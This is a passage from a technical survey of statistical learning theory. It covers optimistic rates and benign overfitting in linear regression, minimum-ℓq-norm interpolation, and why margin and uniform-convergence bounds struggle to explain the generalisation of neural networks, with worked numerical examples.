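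Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, reduce the constant to exactly 1 for Gaussian features, Gaussian noise and a correct linear model. Write L for the test error of a weight vector of length B and L̂ for its training error. Choose any k principal directions to treat as strong, and let S be the total variance of the others. Without its lower-order terms, their result implies that

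√L ≤ √L̂ + √(k/n)·√(L − σ²) + B√(S/n).

The middle term charges for the strong directions by number, and the last term charges for the weak ones by norm. The inequality holds for all weight vectors at once, and the choice of k is part of the analysis only. Three choices cover most of the results so far:

- Treat all directions as strong, so that k = d and S = 0. Ordinary least squares has a training error of about σ²(1 − d/n), and the only L that satisfies the inequality is σ²/(1 − d/n). The excess risk is then σ²d/(n − d). In the opening example, with d/n = 0.5 and σ² = 1, the training error is 0.5 and the inequality gives a test error of 2.
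- Treat no direction as strong. A predictor with a training error of at most σ² and a length of at most B has an excess risk of at most 2σBR/√n + B²R²/n, where R² is the total variance. This is the dimension-free rate under a norm constraint.
- Treat only the strong directions of the two-group model as strong. For the interpolator, L̂ is zero and B√(S/n) is about σ. If k/n is small, L is close to σ².

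The third case extends to ridge regression, which adds a penalty μ‖w‖² to the total squared training error, as long as S + μ is still well below n. The weak features then fit a share S/(S + μ) of each residual, so √L̂ is σμ/(S + μ) and B√(S/n) is σS/(S + μ). These sum to σ for every μ, so the bound on the test error stays at σ² whether the model fits all of the noise (μ = 0), half of it (μ = S) or almost none (μ much larger than S). How closely the model fits the noise has almost no effect on its predictions at new points.

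The lower-order terms are large at ordinary sample sizes. With ten strong directions and 95% confidence, the theorem applies only when there are at least about 24,500 samples. At that size, it still allows a test error twice the formula's value. Reducing this factor to 1.1 requires about 2.5 million samples.

*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) had already proved the case of zero training error for Gaussian data with any covariance and any norm. Its bound recovers the consistency result of Bartlett and colleagues and confirms the α² prediction for interpolators that are longer than necessary. *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Zhou, Koehler and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that the linear model is correct and lets the response depend in any way on a few linear combinations of the features.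 The same inequality holds for the squared shortfall max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩)², and the paper uses this to analyse maximum-margin classifiers on noisy labels.

The features must still be Gaussian. Shamir's example with y = exp(u) shows that this matters when the linear model is wrong. In his example, the variance of the weak features depends on u, which cannot happen with uncorrelated Gaussian features because they are independent.

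### Bounds that use only the fitted model

The inequality also requires S, a property of the feature distribution. A practitioner would prefer a bound computed from only the fitted weights, the sample size and the desired confidence, but Bartlett and Long (2021) show in *Failures of Model-dependent Generalization Bounds for Least-norm Interpolation* that no such bound can be good in general. Their result covers any such bound on the excess risk that holds for all distributions with light enough tails and gets worse by at most a constant factor when the sample size doubles. For every such bound, there are distributions with Gaussian features and a linear relationship on which the interpolator's excess risk is at most of order 1/√n with high probability, but for most sample sizes the bound exceeds a fixed constant at least half of the time.

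Their proof builds two situations that lead to the same fitted model. In the first, the features are Gaussian with one strong direction and about n² weak ones, so overfitting is benign. In the second, the features are distributed uniformly over a fixed list of points drawn from that Gaussian. If the training sample is as large as the list, about 37% of the listed points appear in it exactly once. At each of these points the interpolator reproduces one noisy response, so when the point comes up again with fresh noise, the expected squared error is 2σ² instead of σ². The excess risk is therefore at least about 0.37σ².

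The minimum-norm interpolator depends only on the average response at each distinct point, so its weights do not reveal the repeated points in the second situation. After merging the repeats, the sample looks like a slightly smaller one from a continuous distribution in which some responses are averages of several draws. A bound that depends only on the fitted weights and the sample size therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. Because it has to be large in the second situation, it is also large for the continuous distribution, where overfitting is benign.

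This is compatible with the optimistic rates, because a finite list of points is not Gaussian. The norm therefore explains benign overfitting only if we also assume that the weak part of a new point is nearly perpendicular to the weak parts of the training points. The training data alone give a poor estimate of the variance in the weak directions. In the example with S = 10, about 990 eigenvalues of the sample covariance are close to 0.01, whereas the true variance in each weak direction is 0.00001.

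### Other norms and non-Gaussian features

Other training algorithms tend to find interpolators that are small in other norms. The ℓq norm of w is (Σ|wⱼ|^q)^(1/q), which is the Euclidean length for q = 2, the sum of absolute values for q = 1 and the largest absolute value as q → ∞. Some versions of mirror descent converge to the interpolator with the smallest ℓq norm, and in various regimes the optimiser Adam converges to the one with the smallest ℓ∞ norm.

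The ℓ1 norm favours vectors with few non-zero weights. For isotropic Gaussian features and a sparse w\*, Wang and colleagues showed in 2022 that the excess risk of the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator is about σ²/ln(d/n). Kur and Pathak (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, recover this rate with a geometric proof that avoids the usual comparison theorem for Gaussian processes. With n = 1,000 and d = 1,000,000, the formula gives about 0.14σ², whereas the Euclidean interpolator would lose 99.9% of the signal. But the ℓ1 interpolator's excess risk from noise falls so slowly as d/n grows that the formula gives 0.01σ² only when d/n reaches e¹⁰⁰.

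Minimising an ℓq norm with q slightly above 1 works much better than minimising the ℓ1 norm. Donhauser and colleagues proved in 2022 that with d = n² isotropic Gaussian features and a single non-zero true weight, some q close to 1 gives an excess risk of order σ²/n, up to logarithmic factors. The ℓ1 norm matches the structure of w\* best, but minimising it fits the noise with too few weights.

All these results assume Gaussian features. In 2026 three papers removed this assumption for q > 1. Kur and Bizeul (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, extended the analysis of Donhauser and colleagues to features with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Adamczak and colleagues cover every q between 1 and infinity and general covariances. For q ≤ 2, one version of their theorem only needs independent features with slightly more than 2q′ finite moments, where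 1/q + 1/q′ = 1, and noise with four. Their effective rank for the weak directions is

(Σλⱼ^(q′/2))²/Σλⱼ^(q′),

which is M when q = 2, and in that case their conditions match the best possible ones.

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, give a simple sufficient condition for features with light tails. Suppose there are k strong features and m weak ones, each weak one with standard deviation s, and w\* uses only the strong ones. If k/n is small, overfitting is benign for every fixed q > 1 when

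s²m^(2/q′)·k^max(2/q − 1, 0) ≪ n ≪ m^min(2/q′, 1),

ignoring logarithms. The left side keeps the weak features from taking over the signal, and the right side ensures that there are enough of them for the noise. For n = 1,000 and q = 2, m must be much larger than 1,000. For q = 1.5 it must be much larger than about 32,000, and for q = 1.1 much larger than 3 × 10¹⁶. The condition isn't necessary, since the result of Donhauser and colleagues needs only n² features.

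The ℓ∞ norm has the opposite problem because it depends only on the largest weight. Using all the weak features at once needs no larger a norm than using one, so they easily absorb the signal. To prevent this with n = 1,000 and m = 1,000,000, their standard deviation must be well below 0.00003, compared with 0.03 for the Euclidean norm.

For q = 1, Barzilai and Shamir show that benign overfitting can depend on the features being Gaussian. They replace the Gaussian features with two-valued ones, which are s or −s for the weak features, and keep the covariance the same. If d is larger than 2n·2ⁿ, every pattern of signs across the n training points very probably appears as some weak feature. The smallest norm needed to fit a set of residuals with these features is then their largest absolute value divided by s. The interpolator therefore chooses the strong weight that makes the largest residual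 small, whereas with Gaussian features it would minimise the sum of squares. A few extreme noise values can change this weight substantially. For a suitable noise distribution, the excess risk is at least σ²(ln n)/9 with probability at least 1/5, so it grows with the sample size, while Gaussian features with the same covariance and dimension give benign overfitting. This lower bound is 0.77σ² at n = 1,000, but the construction then needs more than 10³⁰⁴ features. The result shows that a theorem guaranteeing benign overfitting must assume more about the features than their covariance and dimension, but it is weak evidence about real datasets.

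## What margin bounds say about neural networks

A neural network is a sequence of D layers, where D is the network's depth. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a simple function, the activation, to every coordinate of the result. These coordinates are the layer's units, and their number is its width H. A network with five layers, each with a 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrix, has 5.2 million weights, about a hundred for each example in a training set of 50,000.

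In 1998 Peter Bartlett argued that the size of a network's weights matters more for its error than their number. A network with one hidden layer illustrates the idea. Suppose each hidden unit outputs +1 or −1, and the network outputs a weighted sum of them, which is a vote like AdaBoost's. If the absolute values of the output weights sum to A, a margin of γ in the output is a voting margin of θ = γ/A. A hidden unit with d inputs has VC dimension d + 1, so the voting bound V/(θ²n) becomes, up to logarithms,

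(d + 1)(A/γ)²/n.

With 99 inputs, A/γ = 10 and n = 1,000,000, this is 1%, whether the network has fifty hidden units or fifty million. The number of hidden units does not appear in the bound, although A may grow as the network gets wider.

Bartlett's theorem assumes a limit on the sum of the absolute weights into each unit. It covers deeper networks with sigmoid activations, which are S-shaped functions with a bounded output. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) point out in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that the theorem does not apply to the ReLU networks they study, whose activation, max(0, z), has no upper limit.

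### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again. The table gives their results without weight decay (a penalty on the length of the weight vector) or data augmentation.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
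|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.8% | 100% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.1% | 99.8% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.4% | 100% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.5% | 99.3% |

With random labels, test accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing, but training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. The parameter count is little help even for comparing the networks. Small Inception and the network with three hidden layers have nearly the same number of parameters, but their test errors are 14% and 48%.

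Weight decay and random image cropping raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.8% to 89.1%. The network predicts well without them, so they cannot be the main explanation for its test accuracy.

A network with one hidden layer of n ReLU units can fit any labels on n distinct training inputs with only 2n + d parameters, where d is the input dimension. It projects the inputs onto a direction along which they all have different values, and each hidden unit switches on just before one of the projected points. We can then set the output weights in order, since each one corrects the output at its own point without changing the output at earlier points. The direction takes d parameters, the switching points n and the output weights n. These experiments use 50,000 training images of 2,352 numbers each, so 102,352 parameters would be enough, about a sixteenth of what Inception has.

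A class that can fit random signs perfectly has a Rademacher complexity of 1, the maximum, which makes a uniform convergence bound over the whole class useless. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) draws a philosophical conclusion from this about the classical account, in which an algorithm generalises because it chooses from a simple class of models. A simple class keeps the gap between training and test error small whatever the labels are. Test error on random labels has to be high, so a simple class would force training error to be high too. Networks reach a training error near zero on those labels, so their class is not simple, yet their gap on true labels is small.

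The argument is evidence against the class being simple, but a bound can still depend on the fitted network. Fitting noise may take larger weights than fitting a real pattern. It did for the minimum-norm interpolator with ten strong directions, whose squared length rose from 1 to about 100. Margin bounds for networks try to use such differences.

### The spectral margin bound

The best-known bound of this kind comes from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. The margin of a training point is now the network's output for the correct label minus its largest output for any other label. Let L be the share of training points with margin at most γ. Up to constants, logarithms and a term for confidence, every network satisfies

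test error ≤ L + RC/(γ√n), with C = (Π ρᵢsᵢ) · (Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2),

where the product and the sum run over the layers.

- sᵢ is the spectral norm of the layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.
- ρᵢ is the largest factor by which the activation can stretch a difference between two inputs. For the ReLU it is 1.
- bᵢ adds up the lengths of the weight vectors leading into the layer's units, after subtracting a reference matrix chosen before training. The reference can be zero, or the identity for networks whose layers make small changes to their input.

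The product of the sᵢ and ρᵢ limits how much the whole network can stretch a difference between two inputs. The bound includes it because the proof rounds each weight matrix to one of a finite set, and later layers can magnify the rounding error. The product is also needed to make the margin meaningful. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that without it, multiplying the last layer's weights by 1,000 would make every margin a thousand times wider and the bound a thousand times smaller, without changing any predicted label. In the spectral bound, C grows by the same factor as the margins, so the bound stays the same.

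For a single layer with one output, C is the length of w, and the formula becomes the linear bound R‖w‖/(γ√n). For deeper networks, width and depth appear explicitly only in logarithms, but they return through the norms. With zero as the reference, bᵢ/sᵢ lies between 1 and H for a square layer, and it equals H if the matrix preserves the length of every vector. If all D layers are of this kind, C is

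D^(3/2)·H,

even though the network stretches nothing. For D = 5 and H = 1,024 this is 11,449. With R/γ = 10 and n = 50,000, the bound is 512, and it falls below 1 only after 13 billion samples. A classical bound based on the parameter count is of order DH/√n, which is 23 here. Both numbers are useless as limits on a probability, but the bound that counts parameters is the smaller one.

The product of spectral norms can make the bound much looser. A square ReLU layer with the usual random initial weights has a spectral norm of about 2.8, so five layers contribute a factor of 181 and ten layers about 33,000. A typical input passes through such layers with its length almost unchanged, but the bound has to allow for inputs that line up with the most stretched direction of every layer. Bartlett and colleagues (2017) prove that the Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks grows with this product,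 so any bound that holds for all networks with given spectral norms must include it. They have no matching lower bound for the factor that contains bᵢ.

They used the theorem to compare datasets rather than to guarantee an error rate. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random labels, and the raw margins looked similar. After they divided the margins by C and by the size of the data, the margins were clearly smaller for the network trained on random labels. MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits, gave larger normalised margins than CIFAR-10. But CIFAR-100, a similar set of images in a hundred classes, looked as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, although networks predict its labels far better than chance.

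### Ranking trained networks

A bound with a useless value might still rank networks correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested this for more than 40 measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They chose three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 until its training loss reached 0.01, so that differences in fit would not decide the comparison. With repetitions and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks.

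The rank correlation τ compares all pairs of networks. It is 1 if the network with the higher value of the measure always has the larger generalisation gap, and −1 if it always has the smaller one. A measure can score well on τ just by tracking one influential setting. To correct for this, the study also computed the correlation among networks that differ in only one setting and averaged it over the seven settings.

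| Measure | All pairs | Average over single settings | Only depth varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 |
| Parameter count | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 |
| Length of the weight vector | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 1/margin, without normalisation | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 |

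The spectral bound ranks only about 23% of network pairs correctly, well below the 50% expected by chance and worse than the parameter count. This is partly because deeper networks in this collection had smaller generalisation gaps, while the bound and the parameter count both increase with depth.

The path norm multiplies the weights along each route from an input to the output and combines the squares of these products. Sharpness measures the smallest change to the weights that raises the training error above 10%. Its success suggests that a network's sensitivity to changes in its weights is informative, but one cannot work out the size of the test error from a correlation of 0.48.

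Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) object to the averaging because a theory that explains generalisation should not fail badly anywhere in its intended range, and an average can hide such failures. They evaluated 24 measures on 1.6 million pairs of networks, trained on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. The networks in each pair differed in one setting. For each change of setting, they trained ten networks with each value and recorded how often a measure wrongly predicted whether the generalisation gap would grow or shrink. They discarded changes whose effect was within the noise.

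Every measure was wrong every time for at least one change of setting. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but none was reliable for depth or width. Width was hard to test because only 328 of 4,000 changes in width had an effect larger than the noise. Judging a measure by its worst case is strict, since one bad setting is enough to fail it, but failures for depth were common. *Position* (2025) still describes many generalisation measures as fragile.

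Dziugaite and colleagues also use the linear case to explain why a valid norm bound need not identify what causes generalisation. If n is much larger than d, the parameter count alone explains why a maximum-margin classifier generalises. If the classifier does equally well as d increases past n, the explanation has to involve the margin. A bound that contains the length of the fitted vector may then match the test error closely. But rescaling the vector after training changes the bound without changing any prediction, so the length is informative only because of how the algorithm and the data together produced it.

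### Norms that grow with the sample

A bound should at least fall as the sample grows. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that leading bounds can do the opposite. They trained networks with five layers of width 1,024 on MNIST, updating the weights after every single image, until 99% of the training points had a margin of at least 10. With this stopping rule, γ is the same for every sample size. As n increased, they found that

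- the test error fell like n^(−0.43),
- the distance between the initial and the final weights grew at least like n^0.4,
- the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n,
- the spectral bound and a related bound by Neyshabur and co-workers grew at least like n^0.68.

With ten times as many images, the test error fell by a factor of 2.7, but the bounds rose by a factor of at least 4.8. The bounds rose because the norms, which grow during training, increased faster with n than the factor 1/√n shrank. A bound based on the parameter count avoids this problem because the number of weights, though large, does not change with n.

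The distance between the weights learned from two independent datasets, starting from the same initial weights, also grew with n. This suggests that measuring distance from a point other than the initial weights would not remove the growth. The bounds improved when each update used a larger batch of images, so the rates above are specific to the batch size used.

Linear models have a similar difficulty. With isotropic features and d much larger than n, the margin bound stayed at about 4 for every sample size.

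### The flipped-noise dataset

Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence itself, using a linear classifier trained on data without label noise. Each input x has two parts. The first is a signal 2yu with a few coordinates, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second is Gaussian noise in m dimensions with variance 32/m in each, so its squared length is about 32. The classifier's weights start at zero, and one gradient step makes them the sum of yx over the training points.

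Suppose n = 10,000 and m = 10 million. For any point we can split y⟨w, x⟩ into the contributions of signal and noise.

1. The signal weights are 2nu, so the signal contributes 2nu · 2u = 4 at every point.
2. At a new point, the noise is nearly perpendicular to the noise of all training points. It contributes a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 32√(n/m), about 1. The total is negative for only 0.004% of new points.
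3. At a training point, the point's own noise is part of w and contributes its squared length, about 32. The total is about 36, and the classifier makes no training errors.
4. Now reverse the sign of the noise in every training point and keep the signals and labels. Each point's own noise contributes −32, the total is about −28, and the classifier gets every point wrong.

Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the flipped dataset is as likely as the original. Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of reversal for regression. Suppose a uniform convergence bound fails on a random dataset with probability at most 1/4. Then it holds for both the original and the flipped dataset with probability at least 1/2. When it holds for both, it must cover the classifier learned from the original dataset and evaluated on the flipped one, where its error is 100%. That classifier's test error is 0.004%, so the bound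 on the difference between the two errors must be at least 99.99%.

This holds even if the class contains only classifiers that the algorithm produces and that have a tiny test error, which leaves no classifiers to exclude. The usual margin formula, R‖w‖/(γ√n), also fails to fall with n in this example. The weight vector has length 6√n, the unnormalised margin γ is 36 and R is about 5.7, so the formula gives 0.94 for every n.

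Deleting the noise weights would leave a classifier with only a few parameters and an excellent generalisation guarantee. That guarantee does not apply to the original classifier, even though the two classifiers agree on almost all new points.

They found a similar effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the label said which sphere an input was on. As the training set size n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell like 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label, which again gives a dataset with the original distribution. The network misclassified every point in this new dataset. The decision boundary mostly ran between the spheres near new points, but near each training point it bulged far enough that the nearest point on the other sphere got the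 same label.

Their theorem concerns two-sided bounds, which limit the absolute difference between training and test error. As in regression, this limits what the theorem shows, because the test error is far below the error on the flipped dataset. They reply that the standard methods all prove two-sided bounds. They include PAC-Bayes bounds, which cover random perturbations of the weights, although these are usually stated in one-sided form. They leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

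### Surrogate predictors

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a different predictor that stays close to the learned one. For any such surrogate, the generalisation gap of the learned predictor is the sum of three differences:

- the learned predictor's test error minus the surrogate's,
- the surrogate's test error minus its training error,
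- the surrogate's training error minus the learned predictor's.

Only the second difference needs a uniform convergence bound. For the minimum-norm interpolator, the surrogate is the interpolator that the same features would give if the responses had no noise. In the earlier example with ten strong directions, S = 10 and σ² = 1, the surrogate does not fit the noise, so its training error on the noisy responses is about 1. Its test error is also about 1. The three differences are then about 0.011, practically 0 and 1, which add up to the interpolator's test error of 1.011.

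Uniform convergence explains only the negligible difference. Bounding the first difference still requires the effective-rank analysis of benign overfitting, which Negrea and colleagues use for that part of their bound. The bound depends on effective ranks instead of the parameter count, but its constants are unspecified, so it gives no usable number. An earlier version of the paper claimed slightly weaker conditions than those for benign overfitting, but Negrea and colleagues adopted the same conditions after Alexander Tsigler found an error.

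For problems without label noise, they propose a surrogate that discards part of the training data. In their example, each input is a string of bits, labelled by whether more than half are 1. The learned rule is wrong only on the opposites of training points, which have every bit flipped. With 100 bits and n = 10,000, its test error is below 10⁻²⁵, but it gets the dataset of opposites entirely wrong, so uniform convergence fails as before. The surrogate discards the first k bits of every training point and redraws them at random for each prediction. This leaves the expected test error unchanged and makes errors on the opposites rare. Their bound on the gap is about 14% for k = 20 and 0.013% for k = 30.

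These numbers are informative for a model that can fit any labels on n points. But the learning rule in the example contains the correct answer and adds mistakes to it. Finding a surrogate for a real network is much harder, because nobody knows in advance which details of the data the surrogate could discard.

### Margins close to the maximum

Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, keep the margin but use it differently. In their linear problem, the signal is a unit vector μ times the label, and noise with standard deviation s fills the other d − 1 directions. The behaviour depends on

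κ = n/(ds²).

When d is much larger than n, the maximum-margin classifier combines two unit vectors in proportion to their margins on the training data. One is μ, which has margin 1. The other memorises the data and has margin 1/√κ. It is proportional to the sum of the training points' noise vectors, each multiplied by its point's label.

Take s = 0.1, d = 2,000,000 and n = 10,000, so that κ = 0.5. The table compares four unit vectors.

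| Weight on the signal | Weight on the memorised noise | Training margin | Share of the maximum | Error on new points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.82 | 1.73 | 100% | practically 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 82% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 58% | 0 |
| −0.58 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 33% | practically 100% |

All four classify the training data perfectly. The maximum-margin vector gets most of its training margin from memorised noise, but this noise has little effect on a new point, so the signal determines the prediction. A vector with 82% of the maximum margin may contain no signal. The correct vector μ has an even smaller margin, so a wide margin is not necessary for accuracy either. A margin close to the maximum guarantees accuracy because a vector with such a margin must contain some signal. Otherwise, adding signal would widen its margin.

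The vector in the last row shows why ordinary margin bounds fail. The algorithm would learn this vector if the signal pointed the other way, so a bound that works for both directions has to cover it. A bound of the form G/γᵖ must therefore be about 1 at a margin of 0.58, and at three times that margin it cannot be below 1/3 for p = 1 or 1/9 for p = 2. The actual error there is practically zero. Glasgow and colleagues prove that such bounds fail in this way whenever κ is between 0 and 1 and d is large enough compared with n. They also rule out one-sided uniform convergence bounds, which the earlier result had left open, by requiring a bound to work for both directions of the signal.

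Their own theorem states that every vector with nearly the maximum margin has an error of at most

e^(−n/(36ds⁴)) + e^(−n/8).

In the example this is 25%, which is informative, although the theorem does not specify how close to the maximum the margin must be or how large d/n must be. The dimension is still in the formula, and it is harmless only if s is small enough for the signal to be distinguishable from the noise in each direction.

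A similar result holds for a network with one trained layer, on a problem that no linear classifier can solve. The label depends on which of two perpendicular directions contains the signal, whatever its sign. The guarantee contains neither the number of hidden units nor the number of weights. It requires an activation of the form max(0, z)ʰ with h between 1 and 2. For h = 1.5, generalisation without uniform convergence occurs for κ between about 1.04 and 4. For the ordinary ReLU, h = 1, this range is empty. The theorem also assumes that training finds a network with nearly the maximum margin, but gradient descent may not find one when the layers are nonlinear.

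### Fast rates for deep ReLU networks

Recent work has brought the fast rate of linear classification to deep networks. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, prove that gradient descent on the logistic loss reaches an excess risk of order

D⁶/(γ²n),

up to logarithms. The inputs have length one, so apart from D⁶ this is the linear rate (R/γ)²/n. Earlier results at this rate covered networks with one hidden layer, or deep networks with smooth activations and an exponential dependence on depth.

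The margin γ comes from the neural tangent kernel, a linear approximation to the network around its random initial weights, rather than from the trained network. In this approximation, each weight supplies one feature, the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. The assumption is that a linear classifier separates the data with margin γ in this feature space. As in the linear theory, the norm constraint then makes the bound independent of the number of features.

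The approximation holds only if the network is so wide that training hardly moves its weights relative to their number. Li and colleagues need a width of order D¹⁶/γ⁸, partly because the approximation error shrinks only as the sixth root of the width. With D = 5, γ = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, the required width is about 10¹⁹. The bound is 31 at n = 50,000 and falls to 0.01 at n = 156 million.

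Adding parameters never weakens this theorem's guarantee, but the theorem assumes a very wide network, so it does not explain why parameter count doesn't matter at ordinary widths. It also leaves out much of what people want to explain about networks, because the features stay close to their random initial values and the network barely learns new ones.

### An effective dimension for each layer

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the linear approximation and give each trained network its own complexity. For fully connected networks, their bound on the generalisation gap is, in simplified form,

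√( (1/n) Σ (Hᵢ + Hᵢ₋₁) kᵢ ),

where Hᵢ is the width of layer i, and kᵢ is the effective dimension of the features that enter it. As in ridge regression, kᵢ counts the directions in which these features vary appreciably.

A square layer of width H has H² weights. This bound replaces that count with 2Hk, where k is the number of directions the features occupy. This is much smaller than H² if k is much smaller than H, but if the features use all H directions, it equals 2H², twice the number of weights. For five layers of width 1,024 and n = 50,000, the bound takes the following values, with constants and logarithms left out.

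| Effective dimension in every layer | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.45 |

The bound is much smaller than the 512 from the spectral formula, but at this sample size it becomes informative only under extreme compression. Li and Xu report such compression in a ResNet, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10, where most layers had an effective rank at or near zero. In their experiments, the total complexity fell as the networks grew, which neither the parameter count nor the spectral bound would predict. Training also lowered the effective ranks. The formula still includes width, so a larger network has a better bound only if its features compress faster than its layers widen.

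Computing the bound from the training data requires a further assumption, because the unconditional theorem also uses the features of the whole population. Li and Xu assume that the population's features and the observed ones occupy similar subspaces at the relevant precision. They leave deriving this from simpler properties of the features as an open problem. The assumption matters because training data can give a poor estimate of the variance in the weak directions, as it did in the linear interpolation example with S = 10.
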